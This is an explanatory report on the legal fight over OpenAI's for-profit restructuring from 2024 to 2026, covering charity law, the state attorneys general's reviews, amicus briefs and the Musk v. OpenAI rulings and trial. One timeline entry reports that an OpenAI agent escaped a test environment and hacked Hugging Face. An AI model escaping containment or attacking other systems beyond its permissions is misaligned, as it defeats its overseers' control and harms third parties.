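# Legal challenges to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring as an AI safety strategy, 2024 to 2026

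## What did OpenAI want to change, and who could stop it?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015. Since 2019 it has run its business through a for-profit company under that charity, and in December 2024 its board proposed to free the business from the charity's control. Groups worried about the risks of advanced AI, former OpenAI employees and other nonprofits tried to stop or reshape the change. Some filed briefs in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, had already brought. Others petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief law officers, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed it on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had obtained conditions. The opponents relied mainly on charity law, which long predates AI.

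### The charity and the company under it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit. They said they would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They acted partly because Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general, cites a May 2015 email in which Altman wrote that someone other than Google should develop AI first.

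OpenAI soon made this purpose more specific in its Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. The Charter defined OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI wrote the same mission into its articles of incorporation, its legally binding founding document, and the amended version of April 2020 also rules out "the private gain of any person". On this wording, building AGI is one means to the charity's purpose, so the board could stop if it concluded that humanity would be better off with somebody else building it.

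OpenAI (2024) says it raised $137 million in cash as a charity, less than a third of it from Musk, but in 2019 it estimated that AGI would take something like $10 billion. So in March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees took stakes in the new company, and the total payout on each stake was capped. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, as OpenAI expected AGI to make it.

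The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed papers stating at the front that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. When asked at the time why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, Brockman said it needed to write its own rules, including a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

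### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The PBC would have ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's official documents later call this change the recapitalization.

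OpenAI's reason was again the need for money. It wrote that investors were willing to fund the next stage but wanted conventional shares at this scale, and that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of those who financed the mission. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a reply to critics addressed to California's attorney general, added that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had made the money conditional on a change of structure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would end up in control of AGI.

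That is a serious argument for raising capital but a weaker one for removing the nonprofit's control, because investors could in principle have held ordinary shares in a company whose board the nonprofit still chose. OpenAI adopted roughly that arrangement in May 2025.

A PBC's directors have quite different duties from a charity's directors. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The board decides how much weight to give each. Shareholders can sue if they think the board has struck the wrong balance, but members of the public cannot.

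### Why AI safety advocates cared

People who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe valued the old structure because its board could legally put safety ahead of revenue. The board could delay a product or give up a market without justifying the loss to investors. Altman made a similar case to the US Senate in May 2023, when he listed the nonprofit's control, the profit caps and the majority of independent directors among the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. He added that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, gave Microsoft no rights to AGI. Under the December plan, AGI would presumably have belonged to the PBC, although OpenAI had not said so.

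The advocates also had in mind the Charter promise usually called the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI that left no time for safety precautions, so it would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It gave a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. In 2019 it told investors that it would merge with such an organization even if their payouts fell to zero.

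An ordinary company could hardly keep a promise like that, since its owners would be paying for a rival's success. A charity whose purpose is that AGI should go well could keep it without breaching any duty. But the clause was always loose, because OpenAI alone would judge which rival counted as value-aligned, and no outsider had an evident right to demand that it act. Delaware's conditions of October 2025 require the PBC to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. However, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out how OpenAI would now operate, does not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) reported.

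There were also reasonable doubts about the old structure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. Not for Private Gain itself lists lapses under nonprofit control, including rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20 percent of computing power to a safety team. It concedes in a note that a reader might take the list as proof that the structure did not work, but argues that a legal commitment, unlike a voluntary one, at least gives somebody outside the company something to enforce. On that reasoning, the structure was worth defending more because outsiders could take the board to court than because of how the board had behaved.

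### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if they feel cheated. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its purpose and, through that, to the people it is meant to help. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's highest court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that clearly threatens the purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers, and does not bind the charity even if directors with no personal interest approved it.

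Charitable trust law also requires that assets given for a charitable purpose be used only for that purpose. California courts have applied this rule strictly. In a case about a hospital, they held that a new use must fit the original purpose, however worthwhile the new use is. A charity whose stated purpose concerns AGI would therefore not automatically meet this requirement by creating a large fund for schools and clinics.

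The public cannot normally enforce any of this. To bring a claim, a person needs standing, the right to bring that particular claim to court, which generally requires a stake that the rest of the public does not share. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity as "all of humanity", so being a beneficiary does not give anyone such a stake. Judges also have a practical reason for the rule, since a charity that anyone could sue might spend its donations on legal fees.

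The law gives the job to the attorney general instead. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and the *Oberly* court made her office responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there. A California statute makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and for ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation. Both could investigate, negotiate and, if negotiations failed, sue.

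The reach of these powers was less certain than the opponents' letters suggest. OpenAI's lawyers noted that critics had raised questions about the scope of California's authority and which state's law applied, but declined to argue them while talks with both offices were going well. No court has ruled on these questions in OpenAI's case. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) argues that state attorneys general lack the resources to oversee companies of this size, and proposes a federal charter for leading AI laboratories. Jennings's office did hire outside counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, for its review.

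Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose himself rather than leave that to the attorneys general. A donor who gave money for a stated purpose may argue that the gift created a charitable trust and that he can sue over its breach. Musk gave $38 million before he left the board in 2018, and according to the Daily Journal he filed his case in federal court in California on 5 August 2024. OpenAI disputed that his donations, which he made indirectly, created any enforceable trust. Musk also asked California to make him a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name, but Bonta's office refused. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether a donor in his position can enforce OpenAI's purpose.

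### The routes and the groups

Opponents without standing could still present their views in Musk's case through an amicus brief, which a non-party submits to help the court decide. A judge may give it weight or ignore it. A group of former OpenAI employees asked to file one in April 2025. Opponents also risked being subpoenaed, because each side in a lawsuit can legally demand documents or testimony from people outside the case. OpenAI later subpoenaed at least seven groups that had criticized its plan.

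Petitions to the attorneys general went to the officials who had the power to act, and two coalitions used them. Not for Private Gain brought together legal scholars, AI researchers and ten people who had worked at OpenAI. Its leading signatories were:

- Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018
- Encode AI, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI policy
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit represented by the lawyer Tyler Whitmer

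Nobel laureates signed too, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The signatories wanted the nonprofit to keep control of AGI. The other coalition, made up of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, also opposed the December plan, but it was more concerned with the charity's wealth and asked California to move the charity's assets to charities independent of OpenAI.

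Public campaigning ran alongside both routes. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, pointed out that OpenAI had not said in its revised plan whether its nonprofit would own most of the shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the campaigner Bracy (2026) turned next to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets.

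### Timeline

- 9 October 2024: Jennings opens Delaware's review, after news that OpenAI plans to become a PBC.
- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan.
- April 2025: The coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitions Bonta on 9 April. Former employees ask to file their brief in Musk's case on 11 April, and Not for Private Gain follows later in the month.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control. Hedley and a smaller group write to the attorneys general again on 12 May, unsatisfied.
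- 28 October 2025: Jennings issues a statement of no objection. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announces California's concessions, and OpenAI completes the restructuring. The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and the business becomes OpenAI Group PBC.
- 18 May 2026: The jury finds Musk's claims too late, and the judge accepts the finding. Musk announces an appeal, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).
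- June 2026: OpenAI files preliminary papers for a stock market listing.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.
- 9 September 2026: Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joins the Foundation's board. The critics behind the *OpenAI Report Card* count him as the second of its 11 directors with no seat on the PBC's board.
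- 16 November 2026: Bonta sues the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* the state relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, not on its powers over charities.

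## What did outside groups tell the court in Musk v. OpenAI?

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, heard Musk's lawsuit. By November 2024 it contained 26 claims from three plaintiffs: Musk, his AI company xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a member of OpenAI's nonprofit until March 2023. Several claims concerned competition between AI companies and mattered little to safety advocates. The advocates cared about Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit enterprise until the court decided the case.

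To get such an order, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win at trial, that he would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardship favors him, and that the order would serve the public interest. The federal appeals court for the western states lets a strong showing on one point offset a weaker one on another, provided the plaintiff has at least a fair chance of winning. The public-interest requirement gave outside groups a chance to weigh in.

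### Encode's brief

Encode asked for permission to file a brief on 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI published its plan. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode described itself as a youth-led network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. No other organization signed the brief, but two days later Encode (2024) issued a press release with statements of support from Hinton and from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

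Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that concerned the restructuring and stayed out of his antitrust claims. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode declared that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it. Despite this declaration, OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode.

Encode argued first that the public has an interest in safe AI. It cited a statement, signed by Altman, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited a Pew survey from late 2023, in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Encode added that a judge could accept the argument without believing that AI might cause extinction, because AI was already causing harm through biased algorithms, disinformation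 and lost jobs.

Encode argued that the plan would replace directors bound to the charity's purpose with directors who only had to balance that purpose against profit and who, under Delaware's statute, owed the public no duty. It asked how a company seeking returns for investors could legally honor the stop-and-assist clause.

Encode's best evidence was an October 2022 text message from Altman, which OpenAI had just published on its website to embarrass Musk. The message said that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The nonprofit's board could not realistically cancel equity in a company it no longer controlled. The message mattered because, about two years before OpenAI published its plan, Altman had given this power as a reason for choosing the structure that OpenAI now wanted to leave.

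Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset and that no price for it could be high enough. OpenAI had warned investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Encode reasoned that if OpenAI was right, shares in the new company could not make up for the loss of control.

This argument assumes that OpenAI's forecasts are correct. If AGI turns out to be an ordinary, very profitable technology, financial advisers can put a price on control of it. The argument also assumes that the nonprofit's board would use its power, but the board's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 gives some reason to doubt that. Encode did not address whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, the question on which the judge decided his request.

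### Delaware and the other governments

Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, also filed a brief in support of neither side while the motion was pending. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported the brief's main disclosure, that her office was investigating the restructuring.

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings told the court that her office was examining whether the charity's assets would be diverted from their charitable purpose, whether any for-profit company would keep to that purpose, and whether the directors were meeting their duties. Her office would also consider the "entire fairness" test if it applied. This is Delaware's most demanding standard for transactions in which insiders have a personal interest, and it requires them to show that both the price and the process were fair. Jennings wrote that she could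 ask OpenAI to change the terms and would seek an injunction herself if she found it necessary.

Musk's lawyers replied that Delaware's interest was welcome but late (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025). They added that Jennings could not protect Musk or xAI, regulate Microsoft, or claim special competence in federal law. The reply was fair on the antitrust claims but weak on the charity's purpose, which Delaware's courts had made her office's responsibility.

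The federal government commented only on antitrust. According to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission argued on 10 January that OpenAI and Microsoft could not defeat a claim about overlapping boards just by showing that the overlap had ended. The agencies took no position on the facts. Encode is the only advocacy group with a brief on the list of filings that Law360 published with the judge's ruling.

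Musk named California Attorney General Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to attempts to bring him in as a plaintiff, and Bonta asked the judge to remove him from the case. Bonta's office also refused to make Musk a relator, a private party who sues on the state's behalf, because it did not see how the lawsuit served California's public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers received the decision on 14 April 2025 and sent it to the judge the next day with OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

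### The March 2025 ruling

According to Fortune (2025), Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing in early February that it was "plausible that what Mr. Musk is saying is true" and that a jury would find out. She refused the injunction on 4 March, giving her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

The judge had to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a contract or a charitable trust. She treated donations of more than $44 million as undisputed, although other accounts put the figure at $38 million. Musk had no signed agreement setting terms for the money and relied mainly on emails. In a September 2017 exchange, he told OpenAI's leaders to start a company on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied that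 he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive". But OpenAI had produced evidence that Musk himself once considered turning it into a for-profit company. She called his chance of winning a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

She then considered what would follow if a trust did exist. Here her findings favored Musk:

- **Public interest:** OpenAI's certificates of incorporation dedicated it to charitable purposes and ruled out private gain. If a transfer to a for-profit structure put those purposes at risk, the public would benefit from an injunction.
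- **Balance of hardship:** Altman and Brockman had promised at the start not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She saw nothing unfair in holding OpenAI to its existing form for a short time.
- **Irreparable harm:** She agreed that spending public money on turning a charity into a profit-making business does serious harm that cannot be repaired.

The last finding is a little odd, because courts usually call harm irreparable when money cannot make up for it, and she described this harm in terms of donations and tax deductions. But a completed conversion would be hard to undo. She also noted that Musk had weakened his claim of irreparable harm in February, when he and other buyers offered $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets.

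OpenAI also challenged Musk's standing to sue. Musk no longer held any position at the nonprofit, so he could sue only as a settlor, someone who creates a trust by giving property to it. American legal authorities disagree about whether a settlor can enforce a charitable trust. The older edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general, while the newer edition lets settlors sue as well. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer view "for purposes of this motion" and let the trust claim continue.

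That reasoning would not have helped Encode or any other group that had never given OpenAI money. Even Musk's donations did not help him with a separate claim that OpenAI's directors had approved deals in their own interest. Only the attorney general, the charity's current directors, officers and members, and people with relator status can bring such a claim in California. The judge dismissed it because Musk and Zilis were former members.

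Commentators disagreed about how much the ruling favored OpenAI's critics. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the judge found Musk's standing uncertain but signaled that the core claim could succeed if the right party brought it. This encouraged critics to look to the attorneys general, whose standing nobody doubted. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School was more cautious in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), saying the judge thought there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan but needed more evidence.

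Grundfest's reading fits the text better. Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing for the time being and refused the injunction because he had not shown he would probably win. Her favorable remarks about the public interest all depended on a trust she had not yet found to exist. An attorney general would not have needed to prove a trust with Musk, because a charity's own founding documents bind its directors. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on such a claim.

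### What the judge used from the briefs

Gonzalez Rogers had admitted the briefs from both Encode and Jennings, but she cited neither in the March ruling. Her view that an injunction might benefit the public matches Encode's conclusion, but she credited that point to the plaintiffs. She took OpenAI's purpose from its certificates of incorporation, which Musk had attached to his complaint, and her account of irreparable harm from an exchange with Musk's lawyers at the hearing.

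None of Encode's distinctive material appears in her reasoning. She did not discuss AI safety, AGI, the Charter, the duties of a PBC's directors or Altman's message about canceling equity. She also did not mention Jennings's review, although it would have been an obvious reason to leave the matter to Delaware for the time being. The briefs may still have influenced her, since a judge can learn from a brief without citing it, but nothing in the ruling shows that they did.

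Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the federal agencies' statement when she dismissed the claim about overlapping boards. She dismissed it because both of the people concerned had left OpenAI's board before Musk raised the claim.

Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold an early trial on the restructuring in the fall of 2025 because of "the public interest at stake". She expected that the whole case would otherwise not be ready until 2027 or 2028. An early trial could have put pressure on OpenAI, which had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. But by April the expected trial date had moved to spring 2026, so OpenAI could finish the restructuring before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

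### The former employees' evidence

On 11 April 2025, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief from twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft and the other defendants had by then asked the judge to dismiss Musk's claims, and the former employees wanted her to let the case continue. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Richard Ngo and William Saunders. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, noted that most of the twelve had held jobs in AI safety or policy.

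The former employees' main contribution was first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had told its staff. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, they described the nonprofit's control as a key recruiting tool, especially for people worried about safety. Some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would hold OpenAI to its mission. They also cited internal documents and Altman's 2023 assurance to the Senate that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

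The former employees made the same argument as Encode about the promise to stop competing. They added that if a rival got ahead, shareholders who controlled the company would want it to race to catch up, perhaps cutting corners on safety. Lessig argued that the change would also "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments, NBC San Diego reported.

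In a three-page declaration, Todor Markov, a former researcher, wrote that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's requirement that departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticize the company. Until documents with his signature came to light, Altman had denied knowing about the agreements. Markov concluded from this that the Charter had been a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining OpenAI's growth.

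Markov's account of the exit agreements is evidence about Altman's honesty. He inferred his conclusion about the Charter from that account, but a leader who misled staff about the agreements might still have been sincere about the Charter. Markov also had interests on both sides. He worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

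Like Encode, Markov wanted the judge to stop the restructuring but did not want to endorse Musk. He wrote on X that the nonprofit needed to keep control of the company, and that this had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". The two were hard to separate in court, because Musk had brought the case and the judge had to decide his claims.

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It told Goldman that the nonprofit would remain and that it was choosing the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The comparison shows that safety-minded people were willing to work for a public benefit corporation, but it does not address the legal objection that OpenAI had promised to use its assets for a charitable purpose.

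### The rulings on dismissal

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 1 May 2025 without holding the hearing planned for later that month. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), she refused to accept the former employees' brief, explaining in a footnote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

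This is because she was deciding a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. More evidence that OpenAI had made promises could not help Musk at that stage. It might have helped in the injunction dispute, when the judge did weigh evidence, but she had ruled on the injunction five weeks before Lessig filed.

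The former employees' evidence was also only partly relevant to Musk's case. His trust claim depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised him when he was giving money, mostly before he left in February 2018. The former employees joined in 2018 or later, and OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018. Their evidence could show that OpenAI went on making similar promises to its staff, but not what it had promised Musk.

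The judge allowed seven of Musk's claims to continue, as MLex reported in *OpenAI, Altman win narrowing, but not full dismissal, of US claims* (2025). OpenAI's side still faced claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of an implied contract. Microsoft faced two separate claims, for interfering with that contract and for helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. It also remained part of the unjust enrichment claim. The judge dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract because the emails did not amount to one, and she again refused to let Musk and Zilis sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

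Gonzalez Rogers did not reopen the questions of standing or charitable trust, and for the trust claim she referred back to her March ruling. She wrote nothing about harm to the public. OpenAI had also argued that Musk had sued for fraud too late, because Altman had told him about the first for-profit company in 2019 and the law allowed him three years. She could not decide that question on the evidence before her. A year later, the jury decided it for the surviving claims and found against Musk.

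Musk then asked the court to dismiss OpenAI's April claims that he had harassed the company through lawsuits, social media posts and a "sham bid" for its assets. The judge refused in August, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025). OpenAI also failed to end Musk's case before trial, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

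Within weeks of Lessig's filing, before the judge had answered, former employees Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry signed the Not for Private Gain letter to the two attorneys general, Fortune reported. Lessig signed it too. Unlike the judge, Bonta and Jennings could use the former employees' evidence without first deciding what OpenAI had promised Musk.

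## How did the lawsuit end, and what did it decide?

Musk lost because he sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had missed the legal deadline, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged its charity.

### The ruling that sent the case to trial

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial. A judge grants it only if the evidence, even when read in the other side's favor, leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The request covered the four claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman still faced: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (misleading someone in breach of a duty of trust). Microsoft made a similar request.

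Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request on 15 January 2026. She dismissed two claims against Microsoft but kept the aiding and abetting claim, which alleged that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

Gonzalez Rogers had accepted Musk's standing only provisionally in March 2025. She gave fuller reasons in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The California Supreme Court held in *Holt* (1964) that people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust can sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005, a California court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over the terms of a professorship the donor had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that a donor who creates a trust has a sufficient special interest in it.

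OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given his money directly. Some of it went through YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI got its own tax exemption, and some went through donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and let the donor recommend which charity should receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk gave up his legal interest in the money when he gave up ownership of it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because the funds had sent the money where he advised, and because she thought OpenAI's rule would greatly weaken the enforcement of charitable trusts.

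She also rejected an argument that California's statute on suits over charitable assets did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI had built up its assets in California and did most of its work there. She was ruling on Musk's standing, but the same statute lets the attorney general sue, so her reasoning also favored Bonta.

The judge left open until trial whether a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. Musk said he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

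Neither of Musk's two terms was about safety, although the founders had agreed in 2015 that safety "should be a first-class requirement". Some AI safety advocates oppose publishing the most capable models, so they had reason to want him to win on only one term.

### What the internal records showed

Musk's lawyers obtained private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a possible for-profit company and who would run it. Altman and Brockman had assured Musk they wanted to keep the nonprofit. After meeting Musk that November, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In September he had asked himself what would "take me to $1B", and at the trial he valued his stake in OpenAI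 at about $30 billion.

The notes are strong evidence that Brockman doubted his own assurances. They also support OpenAI's account that the founders were mainly trying to escape Musk's control, since Brockman called the negotiations the only chance "to get out from Elon". OpenAI did not set up a for-profit company until March 2019, sixteen months after that November meeting, and kept it under the nonprofit's control.

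According to other records, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit side after creating OpenAI LP. The nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had received more than $250 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap on investors' returns.

The cap also became looser. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion for a payout of up to $60 billion, but that limit was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, doubling about every four years.

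For opponents of the restructuring, the most revealing record was from February 2022. It showed that Altman had told Microsoft of plans to change OpenAI's structure, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". This presumably refers to the tax rule that a charity must not serve private interests. OpenAI's leaders were considering ending the nonprofit's control almost three years before they publicly proposed it and explained it by the need for capital. Both the tax risk and the need for capital could have been real reasons. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the plan in January 2026, after the attorneys general had finished their reviews, though they may have seen it during their investigations.

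She used it as evidence of what Microsoft knew. She also cited an early 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, reacted to OpenAI's commercial plans by writing, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

### What Musk asked for

Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed the remedies he was seeking. The main account of both versions of his request comes from OpenAI, his opponent. In a filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) said that Musk's January list contained a single remedy, a payment of more than $100 billion from the nonprofit to Musk himself.

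Musk's expert witness, Paul Wazzan, reached the figure by multiplying the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk. For example, if the business was worth $500 billion, the nonprofit owned a quarter of it, and Musk's contributions accounted for half of the nonprofit's value, Musk would claim $62.5 billion. An award calculated this way would have taken a large part of the charitable assets that the lawsuit was about protecting.

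On 7 April Musk asked for something quite different:

- OpenAI and Microsoft would return their gains to the nonprofit.
- Altman would leave the nonprofit's board, and both he and Brockman would lose their posts as officers.
- The court would reverse the October 2025 restructuring.
- The court would hold OpenAI to its "original charter commitments" and keep authority over future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals.

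The last request would have created something close to the outside check that safety advocates wanted, but with a judge in charge instead of a safety body. OpenAI pointed out that the new list of requests named no sum. Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the trial that Musk wanted as much as $134 billion for the charity. After the verdict, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) put the figure at $150 billion.

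OpenAI objected that the change came too late and that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, as the judge had already held. It added that under California law, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal.

OpenAI argued that the restructuring should not be reversed because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed it for more than a year and approved it with changes. In 2024, Musk had argued that the court should stop the plan because the two states had not approved it. He had not tried to stop the final version when he learned of it in September 2025. His nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings. In March 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, had told the judge that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case".

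OpenAI chose these passages to suit its argument, but they are hard to dismiss. They also show a drawback of the states' agreements for anyone who still wanted the old structure back. Once the attorneys general had accepted the restructuring, OpenAI could cite their acceptance against a private challenger.

In April 2026, OpenAI also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk, a year after Bonta's office had turned down Musk's own request for help.

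On 16 April the parties agreed to separate liability from remedies and to use an advisory jury (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). An advisory jury gives its view of the facts, but the judge decides. On 24 April Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims. The claims left for trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and aiding and abetting against Microsoft. The case ended before the remedies phase, so Gonzalez Rogers never had to rule on the remedies Musk sought.

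### What the jurors heard

Musk testified for three days from 28 April. He told jurors the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and had sued because he could not control the company himself. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

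Lawyers questioned Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, about whether Musk's gifts carried conditions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had trained its chatbot Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models, Musk eventually answered "Partly".

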